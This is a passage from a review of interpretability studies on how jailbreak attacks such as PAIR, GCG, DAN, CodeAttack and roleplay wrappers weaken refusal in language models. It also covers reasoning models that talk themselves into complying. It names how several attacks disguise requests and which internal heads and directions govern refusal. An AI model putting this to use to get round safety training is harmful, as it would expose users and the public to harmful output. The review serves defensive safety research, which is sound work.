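- GCG, the search method behind the suffix in the Vicuna experiment.

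In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts as safe in every layer. They classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful in the last ones, and GPTFuzz prompts ended near the boundary. The early readings are weak evidence, because the probes were less accurate in those layers even on plain requests. The first three attacks also had the highest success rates in this model, 36–41%, compared with 23–30% for the other four.

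He and colleagues interpret a safe reading from their probes as a sign that the attack has deceived the model about harm. But the probes may have detected whether the model was about to comply or refuse. When the researchers translated the probe directions into words, two of the three probe types gave "Sure" and "certain" on the safe side and "cannot" and "Sorry" on the harmful side. The linear probe gave "Yes" and "not" among mostly unrelated words. He and colleagues treat these words as confirmation that the probes detect safety, but a probe that detected an imminent refusal would yield the same words.

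In some successful jailbreaks, the model began with a refusal before answering. For the same change in the heads that promote refusal or agreement, the harm readings for these prompts were higher than for prompts the model answered directly. We would expect this if the probe picked up the first few words of the model's upcoming response. It is harder to explain if the probe measured only whether the model had recognised the harm, since the model complied in both cases. If the averages for AutoDAN and PAIR include failed attempts, which were the majority in Llama-2-7B, this would also raise the harm readings for those attacks. Like Ball and colleagues' study, this one had no harmless requests in the same wrappers for comparison.

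### Two attention heads

The same study looked for attention heads that directly promote refusal or agreement by measuring how much each head's output favoured a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows each head's activity, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests or the agreement head's average on plain harmless ones.

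| Prompt | Attack success rate | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | – | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Plain harmful | 0% | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| ReNeLLM | 41% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 37% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 36% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 30% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPTFuzz | 26% | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| GCG | 24% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 23% | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The paper's text says that every attack suppresses the refusal head, but its own figures show otherwise. PAIR and GCG left that head at 0.9997 and strongly activated the agreement head. GPTFuzz did nearly the reverse, weakening the refusal head while barely activating the other. (The text also gives DeepInception's refusal figure as 0.9997, where the results table has 0.0997.)

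The GCG result differs from what Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen 1.8B, where an optimised suffix suppressed the refusal direction. The two studies used different models, and a single attention head can stay active while others weaken.

An attack's effect on these heads also varies between models. In Vicuna-7B, the activity of the corresponding refusal head stayed at 1.00 under both ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, even though CodeChameleon succeeded 68% of the time, more than any other attack on that model. The model often complied while this head was fully active, so the head's activity can't fully explain whether it complies.

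He and colleagues report that attacks with larger effects on the two heads also produce safer probe readings, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some correlation was to be expected because the two measures are not independent. The researchers used the probe directions to choose the two target words, then chose heads by their effect on those words.

This method also finds heads that directly affect the choice of the next word, which tend to be in the later layers. It can miss earlier heads that detect harm and pass that information on. Yin, Han and Li (2026) distinguish two groups of heads in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. Attack templates suppress the first group, and directly suppressing a few of its heads was enough to make the model comply with requests it normally refused. The second group sustains a safety signal in the middle layers during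 the attack. On this account, a jailbreak can suppress the heads that cause refusal while others still detect the harm.

### How reading position explains much of the conflict

Ball and colleagues read the end-of-instruction tag, and He and colleagues read the last token of the prompt. Both tokens are at the position where the answer starts, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there grouped by whether the model refused, not by whether the request was harmful. A lower harm reading at that position is therefore compatible with largely intact recognition of harm at the request itself, as in Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay study.

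Ball and colleagues knew that the token position they used might capture the decision to refuse, so they repeated the analysis with a second harmfulness direction, built by averaging activations over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT, but their general conclusions stayed the same.

In this repeat, the researchers built the direction differently but still took the reading at the end-of-instruction tag, so the result doesn't show whether the model still recognizes harm at the request itself. The smaller drops could mean that the second direction contains less of the refusal signal. They could also arise because a direction averaged over many tokens fits the activations at any single token less closely, which would shrink every difference. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to take the reading at the request, for harmful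 and harmless requests in the same wrapper.

Kumar and Ahuja also found that token position matters in somewhat newer models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B. They took a successful jailbreak and replaced small parts of its activations with the corresponding parts from the plain request, one concept at one token at a time, until the model refused. In a Llama model, this took six replacements on average. The most effective replacements were at tokens of the user's message in the earlier layers, and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in the later layers.

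The early-layer result could occur even if the jailbreak had not damaged the model's recognition of harm at the request. Kumar and Ahuja stretched or compressed the plain request to match the length of the whole jailbreak message, including the wrapper. A replacement could therefore insert part of the harmful request into a wrapper token, which would make the message look more harmful.

The studies also made different comparisons. Zou and colleagues tested whether harmful and harmless instructions were still separable under attack, while Ball and colleagues and He and colleagues measured how far harmful prompts had moved from their usual position. A wrapper that shifts every score equally would move the harmful prompts but leave them separable from harmless ones, so the findings could be compatible even if all three studies had used the same token.

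Asking a model whether a prompt is harmful gives further reason to doubt that a safe reading means the model cannot recognise the harm. ReNeLLM and DeepInception prompts read as safe in every layer of Llama-2-7B, but when Ding and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about such prompts, it labelled most of them harmful. The newer model may be better at recognising harm, and being asked may also have helped it do so.

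### What reading position leaves unexplained

If readings just before the answer mainly reflect the decision to refuse, they should fall whenever a jailbreak makes the model comply. They fell only slightly in MPT 7B, although several attacks succeeded on more than 75% of requests. This may be because the harmfulness direction controls refusal less well in MPT. In the paper's example, adding it to a harmless question about peaceful advocacy made MPT give a disclaimer and then a normal answer, while the other three models refused their example questions outright. The small drop for evil_confidant in Qwen needs a different explanation, because the direction caused refusals in that model.

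Where the reading is taken also doesn't settle whether CodeChameleon hides harm from the model. In most of the other attacks, the request is readable somewhere in the prompt, so a researcher can check whether the model recognizes the harm there. CodeChameleon encrypts the request, and the model has to decode it before it can register what is being asked. A safe reading in every layer could mean that the model doesn't recognize the harm at that point but does once it has written out the decoded request. Comparing harmfulness and refusal readings for each attack, as *HARC* does for three, is more informative than assuming all attacks work the same way.

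A single plain request is a poor baseline for attacks spread over several turns, because the harm may only emerge from the conversation as a whole. In Crescendo, for example, the attacker starts with harmless-looking questions and uses the model's own replies to lead it towards a harmful answer. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) applies harm readings to such conversations.

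The models in the three main comparisons are small and old by current standards. None has more than 14 billion parameters, and all date from 2023 or 2024. Vicuna appears in all three comparisons, and Vicuna-1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so agreement between those models is not fully independent evidence. In the study by He and colleagues, the key heads were in the same places in the Llama 2 and Vicuna models of each size. Stronger safety training could change how harm and refusal are linked, so researchers need to repeat the comparison on current models before relying on these results.

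## Tracking harm recognition while the model answers

A harm reading taken just before the answer can miss later changes. As the model writes its answer, perhaps hundreds of tokens long, it computes new activations for each token from all the text so far, including its own words. The activations on the request stay fixed, but the harm signal can appear or disappear at later positions. Readings also differ between layers at the same token.

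Even within the prompt, the last position can understate the refusal signal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) intervened on the activations at each position of a harmful request and recorded how often this triggered a refusal. The refusal signal emerged just after the harmful words, for example at the question mark, and had weakened by the end of the prompt.

### Directions for the prompt and the answer

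*HARC* provides the fullest measurements, tracking harmfulness and refusal from the prompt into the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the prompt, it used Zhao and colleagues' method, which takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the template token after it. It compared 300 harmful requests from AdvBench with 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

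For the answer, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens that the model wrote. This needed examples of harmful answers, which the models would normally refuse to give, so the researchers removed the refusal direction while the model was writing. They then calculated two more directions:

harmfulness in the answer = average harmful answer − average harmless answer

refusal in the answer = average refusal − average harmful answer

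In Llama, the two prompt directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and differed most in the late layers, so the main comparison uses layer 27.

### Where three attacks fall

The researchers scored successful prompts from three attacks: PAIR, the DAN family of persona prompts, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Prompt | Harm at the end of the request | Refusal just before the answer | Harm during the answer | Refusal during the answer |
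|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful | High | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High | High |
| PAIR | Below harmless prompts | High | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |

At face value, the three attacks work in different ways. Under DAN, the harm reading is high but the refusal reading is low, which fits transmission loss or a shifted refusal threshold. Under CodeAttack, the harm reading is very low until the model starts to answer, which fits blindness to harm. PAIR is harder to explain, because the refusal reading is high even though the harm reading is low and the model complies.

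The pattern is less clear in Qwen. DAN and PAIR prompts both had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal, with DAN closer to the plain harmful requests, but another passage of the paper says that PAIR pushed the harm reading below zero in both models. CodeAttack prompts looked like harmless ones in Qwen too. The paper describes the answers to CodeAttack prompts as showing moderate harm in one place, but as clustering with harmless answers in another.

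The study included no harmless requests in the same wrappers, so CodeAttack's low harm reading may come partly from the code format. The researchers computed the harmfulness direction from ordinary English requests. If the model represents harm differently when reading code, that harm would not show up along this direction.

### The puzzle of PAIR

*HARC* suggests that the model represents PAIR's rewrites as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts because they resemble educational or safety-minded questions. But PAIR's negative harm reading was strongest in layers 0–4 and 28–32. In the first few layers, a token's activations still depend heavily on which token it is, so a strong reading there suggests a surface feature.

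Final punctuation could plausibly lower the harm readings of PAIR prompts. AdvBench requests are short commands that usually end in a word, while PAIR prompts are usually prose ending in a full stop or question mark. If the harmfulness direction partly separates requests by how they end, PAIR prompts would have low harm readings regardless of what they asked for.

The high refusal reading also makes blindness less likely, because something in the prompt must have caused it and harm is the obvious candidate. However, a PAIR-style rewrite of a harmless request might also produce a high refusal reading. In a rewritten request, the harmful part may come several sentences before the end, so the model could register it there without producing a strong harm signal at the last token. Measuring the signal across all the request's tokens would test this.

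The model may comply because something outweighs the refusal signal, such as the agreement head that He and colleagues found active under PAIR in Llama-2-7B. The refusal signal may also have been present but too weak to prevent compliance. The comparison covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether the refusal reading was higher when PAIR failed. A third explanation is that the direction at layer 27 may reflect refusal without controlling it. Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure would have excluded a layer that late.

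PAIR is also an exception to the paper's conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

### Harm readings from the model's own answer

*HARC* concludes that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. This is plausible because a CodeAttack answer can state openly what the prompt disguised. But the harmfulness direction for answers is the difference between harmful answers and ordinary chat, which also differ in topic and style. A high reading could therefore mean only that the answer discusses weapons or fraud, even if the model doesn't represent it as something to avoid. It would be better to compare harmful answers with harmless ones on the same topics.

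The high refusal readings during harmful answers need even more careful interpretation, because they result partly from how the researchers built the directions. At layer 27, the harmfulness and refusal directions for answers had a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The harmfulness direction runs from the average harmless answer to the average harmful one, so moving along it also raises the refusal score, by 27% of the distance in Llama and 69% in Qwen. A fully compliant harmful answer would have a higher refusal score than a harmless answer even if the model had no tendency to refuse.

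The plotted answer readings also come from the token where each category's reading peaks. A brief disclaimer in an otherwise compliant answer could therefore look like a strong refusal signal. The paper interprets the signal as a refusal that came too late to change the answer, but an overlap between the two directions could produce the same measurements.

One way to avoid the influence of harmful text is to read the answer positions before they contain any. Diffusion language models allow this because they start with a blank answer and fill it in over several steps. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that readings from these blank positions carried safety information that complemented the readings from the prompt.

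### Changes during reasoning

Reasoning models have more opportunity to switch between complying and refusing before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested when four such models become committed to refusing. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains, so for some requests the reasoning determined whether the model refused.

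The researchers examined 32 requests for which the outcome depended mostly on the chain. In a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often decided the result. For one request, an opening that described someone else asking for help led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while an almost identical opening that treated the task as the model's own led to nearly complete compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, the outcome became clear more gradually.

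Yong and Bach studied what they call self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way into complying, and measured how perceived harm changes at the sentences where this happens. To find a direction for perceived harm, they instructed a Qwen model to classify questions as safe in some runs and unsafe in others, then compared its activations over the two sets of replies. They built a compliance direction in a similar way and applied both directions to s1.1-7B, a reasoning model derived from the same Qwen model.

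Across 102 hand-checked examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence lowered perceived harm by 2.9 points on the paper's scale and raised compliance by 3.1. As a control, the researchers regenerated the sentence from the same point in the reasoning until it no longer contained a self-jailbreaking justification. Perceived harm then changed by 0.1 and compliance by −0.2. Because the preceding text was identical, the new sentence caused the difference in the readings. Sentences that assumed a benign user lowered perceived harm the most (−4.1), and speculation about legal exceptions lowered it the least (−1.9).

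The direction could partly reflect wording, because a sentence that proposes an innocent explanation resembles the text of a "safe" verdict. A justification also doesn't always lead to compliance. After the researchers retrained the model with a small amount of safety data, about 37% of its safe replies still followed reasoning that contained a justification.

The readings also depended on whether the direction was built from tokens in the model's replies or in the prompts. Before the reasoning began, harmful requests had negative scores with the reply-based direction, as if the model considered them safe, but strongly positive scores with the prompt-based one. The sign of a score therefore cannot establish whether the model perceives harm. In the one chain of thought that the paper analyses with both directions, both showed perceived harm falling at the same sentences, so the change during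 reasoning seems more reliable than the absolute level.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a more abrupt change. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. When they cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

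They take the earlier plateau as evidence that the models had recognised the harm. However, the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it can't separate harm from refusal. It was also trained only on final tokens, which makes its scores in the middle of the reasoning less certain. If the plateau does reflect harm recognition, the sudden drop looks like transmission loss, while self-jailbreaking looks more like a gradual loss of recognition.

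### Refusal signals in the output probabilities

The first few words of an answer can matter as much as the reasoning before it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied attacks that dictate those words. It found that harm recognition, measured on the prompt, was at full strength when models complied, and that refusal depended on the early part of the answer.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tracked this early period without looking at activations. At each token, they compared the model's scores for words typical of compliance, such as "Certainly", with its scores for words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry". The margin between the two is positive when the model favours compliance. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under three attacks, using 60 harmful requests for each pairing of model and attack.

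Successful and failed attacks diverged within five tokens. The average margin over those tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.680 for the margin before the first token. In one Mistral example, a failed attack turned towards refusal at the fifth token, while a different attack with the same question succeeded and turned only at the 42nd.

The overall AUROC of 0.771 partly reflects differences between models and attacks. Calculated separately for each combination of model and attack, the AUROC averaged 0.717, and it was only 0.550 for Qwen with an optimised suffix. A simple check for refusal keywords scored 0.748 overall, so most of the predictive power may come from seeing the model begin to refuse.

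In 40.0% of failed attacks and 7.7% of successful ones, the margin started on the compliance side but averaged on the refusal side over the whole answer. Some difference between the two groups is inevitable, because many failed attacks end in a written refusal. More surprisingly, the average margin stayed on the compliance side in about half of the failed attacks. The answers in those cases may be safe ones that don't contain a refusal, or refusals that the fixed word list missed.

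The margin tracks refusal better than it tracks harm. It changed in the same direction as a measure of refusal taken from the activations in 10 of the 12 combinations. The agreement was strong in Llama but did not hold under two of Qwen's three attacks. Harmless requests with an optimised suffix averaged −0.52 in Mistral and −0.60 in Qwen, on the refusal side, while harmful requests averaged +0.16 and +0.71. A negative margin is therefore not evidence that the model has recognised harm. Harmless answers may score lower because they use fewer of the listed compliance words, such as "Step 1".

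### Changes from layer to layer

Recognition could also fade between layers while the model processes a single token. In an exploratory online post, Hoffend (2025) looked for this in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. For each of 300 test cases, Hoffend measured the distance between the activations of a harmful prompt and those of a harmless version, then subtracted the distance between the harmless version and a paraphrase of it. The remainder was meant to capture the harmful intent.

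For plain harmful prompts, this signal peaked at layers 75–77 and then fell by 6–13% before the output. For 60 jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. One interpretation is that the model detects the harm and later layers override it.

Hoffend warns that the jailbreaks' unusual format could produce the same pattern, because the study did not put harmless requests in similar wrappers. Hoffend also notes that the results are correlational, come from one model and use activations at a single forced token, a space. A more basic problem is that, in the published jailbreak example, the supposedly harmless version asks the same question about breaking into a car as the jailbreak, which only adds a fake system instruction. The signal in that case measures the effect of the wrapper, so its decline does not show whether the model still recognises the harm.

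A newer study, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), found no such decline. It trained a separate harm direction for each layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and read it at the last token of the prompt. For harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, the reading was near zero in the early layers and rose steadily towards the output. For jailbreaks, it increased in 83% of the steps from one layer to the next.

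This result doesn't rule out an override either. The researchers did not separate jailbreaks that worked from those the model would have refused, and a rising reading is expected in refused prompts. They also chose each layer's direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as possible, so the rise may show that the two groups become easier to separate in later layers. Those layers might not use that information to refuse.

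### When a model is blind to harm

A claim that a jailbreak blinds a model to harm has to specify when. If the CodeAttack readings are right, Llama is blind while it reads the prompt but not while it writes the answer. A high harm reading from the answer therefore doesn't refute blindness at the time the model began to comply, and a low reading from the prompt doesn't show that the model never recognised the harm. Late recognition isn't evidence of transmission loss either, because the model had no harm signal to pass on when it started to answer. (It does suggest that monitoring the answer could catch attacks that a check on the prompt would miss.)

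A reasoning model may recognise the harm in a request, then reject that judgement while reasoning and begin its answer with a much weaker harm signal. An experimenter who measured the signal only at the end of the reasoning would call this blindness, while one who measured it only at the request would call it a shifted threshold or transmission loss.

To tell these cases apart, the experimenter should take readings at the request, at the end of any reasoning, just before the answer, and during the answer's first few dozen tokens. Each reading needs its own comparison between harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, because a direction's zero point can change with the position and with the tokens used to build it. For readings during the answer, the harmless requests should also cover the same topics as the harmful ones, so that a difference in topic isn't mistaken for recognition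 of harm.

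## Testing which internal signals control refusal

To test whether a model uses the harm information that a probe reads, experimenters edit the activations and check whether refusal changes. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this kind on a jailbreak, and their results for roleplay favour transmission loss. They had found that the harm signal was weakened just before the answer, and editing the activations there brought refusals back.

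### Why a readable signal may play no part

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons why an accurate probe may reveal nothing about behaviour. The probe may have picked up misleading features of the prompts or fitted noise. Even if it detects the right property, later layers may never use that property.

Probes can easily fit noise. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on 48 prompts, with thousands of activations for each. The probes reached 100% accuracy on those prompts even when Frank shuffled the labels. On new prompts, the probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while those trained on the true labels scored 73–100%. Testing on new prompts can therefore reveal whether a probe has only fit noise, but it can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

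Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested directly whether Gemma-2-9B uses the information a probe reads from its activations when it labels factual statements true or false. They split the activations into simpler features and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

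Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such activations in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where replacing them changed the count. A failed harm probe therefore doesn't rule out a signal that affects refusal.

Yin and colleagues found attention heads that stayed active during successful jailbreaks, which is another example of a readable signal that was not enough to cause a refusal. The signal may not have represented harm, because the heads responded even more strongly to the text of the attack templates, and the researchers did not test harmless requests in those templates.

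### What an edit can show

One kind of edit adds or subtracts a fixed direction, as in the earlier experiments with refusal directions and jailbreak vectors. Another replaces some activations with those recorded while the model processed a different version of the same request.

Adding a fixed direction to a model's activations changes them in the same way for every prompt. If later layers simply add this change to the evidence of harm, the edit shifts the threshold for refusing, whatever the jailbreak did. Replacing activations with those from another run can restore a lost difference between harmful and harmless requests, but that difference comes from the other run. Replacement could therefore restore refusal even if the jailbreak had blinded the model to harm.

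If editing a model's activations restores refusal on a jailbroken prompt, those activations can influence the decision to refuse. To identify what the jailbreak did, the experimenter also needs to measure how strongly the model represents harm at the request's tokens and test how the same edit affects its responses to harmless requests.

### Measuring the signal at two positions

Chowdhury and colleagues gave four models their matched requests (520 pairs from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench), both plain and in the four roleplay wrappers. They then divided the harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly into those it still refused in a wrapper and those it no longer refused.

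For each group, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the request and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did the same at the answer-start position. If r is the resulting difference without a wrapper and δ is the difference with one, the score is:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The paper calls this score "harmfulness retention" when it is measured at the request and "refusal transfer" when it is measured at the start of the answer. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. In the earlier two-number example, r was (4, −3). A wrapped difference of (2, −1.5) points the same way but is half as long, so it scores 0.5. A wrapped difference of (3, 4) is as long as r but at a right angle to it, so it scores 0.

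The table gives the scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Request, refusal removed | Answer start, refusal removed | Answer start, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. The gap between the last two columns also remained when the researchers computed r from a separate set of requests and used that r for both groups.

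The answer-start scores are low because the difference both shrank and changed direction. On AdvBench, when the wrapper removed the refusal, the difference kept 88–99% of its length at the request but only 17–29% at the answer start in the three models with both groups. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, the answer-start difference shrank more when the wrapper removed the refusal than when the model still refused.

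Gemma, the only model whose system message did not change with the wrapper, showed the same pattern as the others. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, in Qwen3 with reasoning on, and with automatically generated roleplay prompts.

### Transmission loss or a moved criterion

The difference between the model's internal signals for harmful and harmless requests shrinks before the answer begins, so transmission loss explains these results better than a shift in the refusal threshold alone.

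This difference, like other readings just before the answer, partly reflects the decision to refuse, so it would shrink however the jailbreak worked. But that can't easily explain why the difference fell to 26–30% of its original strength on requests that the model refused both with and without the wrapper. The decision might still explain some of that drop, since a hesitant refusal might produce a smaller difference than a firm one.

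The high scores at the request are weaker evidence of recognition than they look, because the harmful and harmless versions contain different words and because wrapper text after the request can't affect the activations there. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge the second point and do not claim to have isolated a failure of transfer. An edit that changed the model's verdict on whether the request is harmful, as in the reply inversion task, would be better evidence that these scores reflect harm.

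The score also compares averages and ignores how much activations vary within each group. If the wrapper reduced that variation, d′ at the answer start could have fallen less than the score suggests.

### Restoring and removing refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weakened difference affects refusal by adding the missing part, r − δ, to the answer-start activations of wrapped harmful requests, one layer at a time. They call this repair. They also did the reverse with plain harmful requests, subtracting the part of the activations along r.

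At the best settings on AdvBench, repair made Llama refuse 100% of the requests under every wrapper. Gemma refused 92–100% and Qwen2.5 refused 71–100%, depending on the wrapper. Repair raised Qwen3's refusal rate by 99 and 100 percentage points under two wrappers, but by only 0.2 points under a third. Subtraction stopped 95–96% of Llama's refusals and 65–76% of Gemma's, but lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by at most 6.4 points.

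These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they had used to compute them. Subtracting the component once removes it, but the best results came from subtracting two to three times as much, which reverses it. The best repairs also overshot, adding 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference.

The tests show that the answer-start activations can control refusal in most of these models. But the researchers applied the repair only to harmful requests, so the tests don't show whether it restored the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An edit that made the model refuse everything would also have scored 100%.

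### Side effects on harmless requests

A later experiment in the same paper included harmless requests and tested on requests that were not used to compute the directions. The researchers started from prompts with a scenario and a suffix of instructions but no persona. They then shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average for prompts without the scenario or for prompts without the suffix. The table shows the change in refusal rates, in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

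| Model | Scenario edit, harmful | Scenario edit, harmless | Suffix edit, harmful | Suffix edit, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 | +33.1 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 | +31.9 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 | +37.5 | +6.9 |

After the scenario edit, Gemma refused 88.6% of harmless requests. A much lower threshold for refusing would produce this result, but it doesn't mean that roleplay had raised the threshold. The edit pushes all prompts in the same direction, so it would tend to have the same effect on a model that had lost sensitivity to harm.

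A small rise in harmless refusals doesn't prove that an edit restored sensitivity either. Llama's suffix edit raised harmful refusals by 33.1 points and harmless ones from 0.4% to 3.1%. If the harmful and harmless distributions are equally wide, lowering the cut-off enough to add 33.1 points to the hit rate would raise a false-alarm rate of 0.4% to at least about 3.6%. The observed 3.1% is near that figure, so the result is close to a pure criterion shift.

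One of the four combinations behind that average does look more selective. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 70.2 points and refusals of harmless requests by 4.3, whereas a pure criterion shift would have made the model refuse more than a quarter of harmless requests. For this combination, the edit may have made later layers respond more to the evidence of harm.

### How scenario and suffix combine

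The scenario and suffix had much larger effects together than separately. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 points across four models. Adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by an average of 53.7 points.

Percentages can exaggerate such an interaction, because the same shift in the cut-off changes the refusal rate more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Converting the refusal rates given earlier for three of the models to standard deviations provides a rough check. Those models refused 78.0% of requests with no wrapper, 64.0% with the scenario alone and 64.6% with the suffix alone. If each component raised the cut-off by a fixed amount, the models would refuse about 48% with both. They refused only 23.7%, so the interaction is present on this scale too, at least for the averages.

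With the persona present, the same calculation predicts 5.6%, and the actual figure was 4.4%. The effects of the scenario and suffix then seem to add normally, perhaps because the persona already produces some of the effect they have in combination.

The automatic judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain. If enough of those labels were wrong in the same direction, the interaction in harmful compliance could disappear or reverse.

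### Locating the effect in Llama-3.1-8B

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible for these effects, using one wrapper and no persona. They tested individual attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. They replaced each component's output at the start of the answer with its output for the same request without the scenario or without the suffix. The table shows the effects on 258 harmful requests.

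| Wrapper part | Replaced component | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Three heads in layer 15 | −56.2 points | +62.8 points |
| Suffix | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 points | +39.1 points |
| Suffix | Three heads in layer 12 | −29.5 points | +35.3 points |

Replacing the three scenario heads reduced harmful compliance more than replacing all the attention heads in layer 15, which reduced it by 37.2 points. Other heads in the layer must have partly cancelled the effect. The reverse edit, inserting the three heads' scenario outputs into prompts without a scenario, had a weaker effect, raising harmful compliance by 20.5 points.

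The most informative result is that replacing the three scenario heads' outputs raised refusal of harmless requests only from 0.4% to 0.8%, or from one request to two. With equal widths, adding 62.8 points to the hit rate by moving the cut-off alone would take a shift of at least 1.8 standard deviations, enough to raise harmless refusals to about 19%. Unequal widths of the kind Cacioli found would make the expected rise larger.

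This looks like restored sensitivity. Without the scenario, the three heads must have pushed harmful requests towards refusal more than harmless ones, and the scenario must have reduced that difference. The replacement came from a different prompt, so it can't show on its own whether the harm information was still present elsewhere in the wrapped run. Combined with the readings at the request, the result supports transmission loss better than the repair test does.

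The harmless requests are a poor control here. Even before the edit, only 14.3% of the model's replies to them gave useful help, while 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge also labelled 31.4% as harmful compliance, even though the requests were harmless. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the model was handling these requests normally. The test set was also not fully independent, since 230 of the 258 requests had already appeared in earlier analyses.

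The researchers did not find a pathway connecting these components. To test whether the suffix MLP worked through the three suffix heads, they replaced the MLP's output while holding the heads at their original values. The MLP's effect did not change. Tests of other later components gave no clear result. The scenario heads responded to whether the prompt asked for an activity to be carried out or analysed, but they also responded to different wordings of the same instruction, so their function remains unclear.

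### A possible route from detection to refusal

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) may have found part of the missing pathway. The study used plain prompts to look for attention heads that help turn detected content into refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model, it identified a "gate" head in a middle layer and later heads that strengthen the refusal signal. Disabling the gate weakened five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

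No single head controlled whether Phi refused. In a human-scored test, Phi refused all 33 harmful requests without an edit, 32 with an edit to the gate alone, and eight with an edit to ten heads across several layers. A jailbreak could therefore cause transmission loss by weakening the signal before it reached these heads or by disrupting several of them, but Frank did not test roleplay.

In the study, requests written in a substitution cipher produced a different pattern from roleplay. The cipher reduced the harm reading in the middle layers by 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma, and the gate lost almost all its measured influence. In Phi, the reading rose again in later layers, after the gate had acted. The model therefore detected little of the harm at the point where this route to refusal begins, though it may have detected some later.

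When Frank put the activation from the uncoded request into Phi's gate, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, by an automatic count. The same edit restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had refused only nine of the 120 requests before they were encoded.

### Competition between continuation and refusal

A jailbreak could also move the criterion by strengthening the model's tendency to continue an answer. Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026). They used an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer, then disabled attention heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if disabling it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if disabling it made the attack succeed less often.

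The table shows the attack's success rate in LLaMA-2 with three heads of each kind disabled.

| Heads disabled | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 58% |
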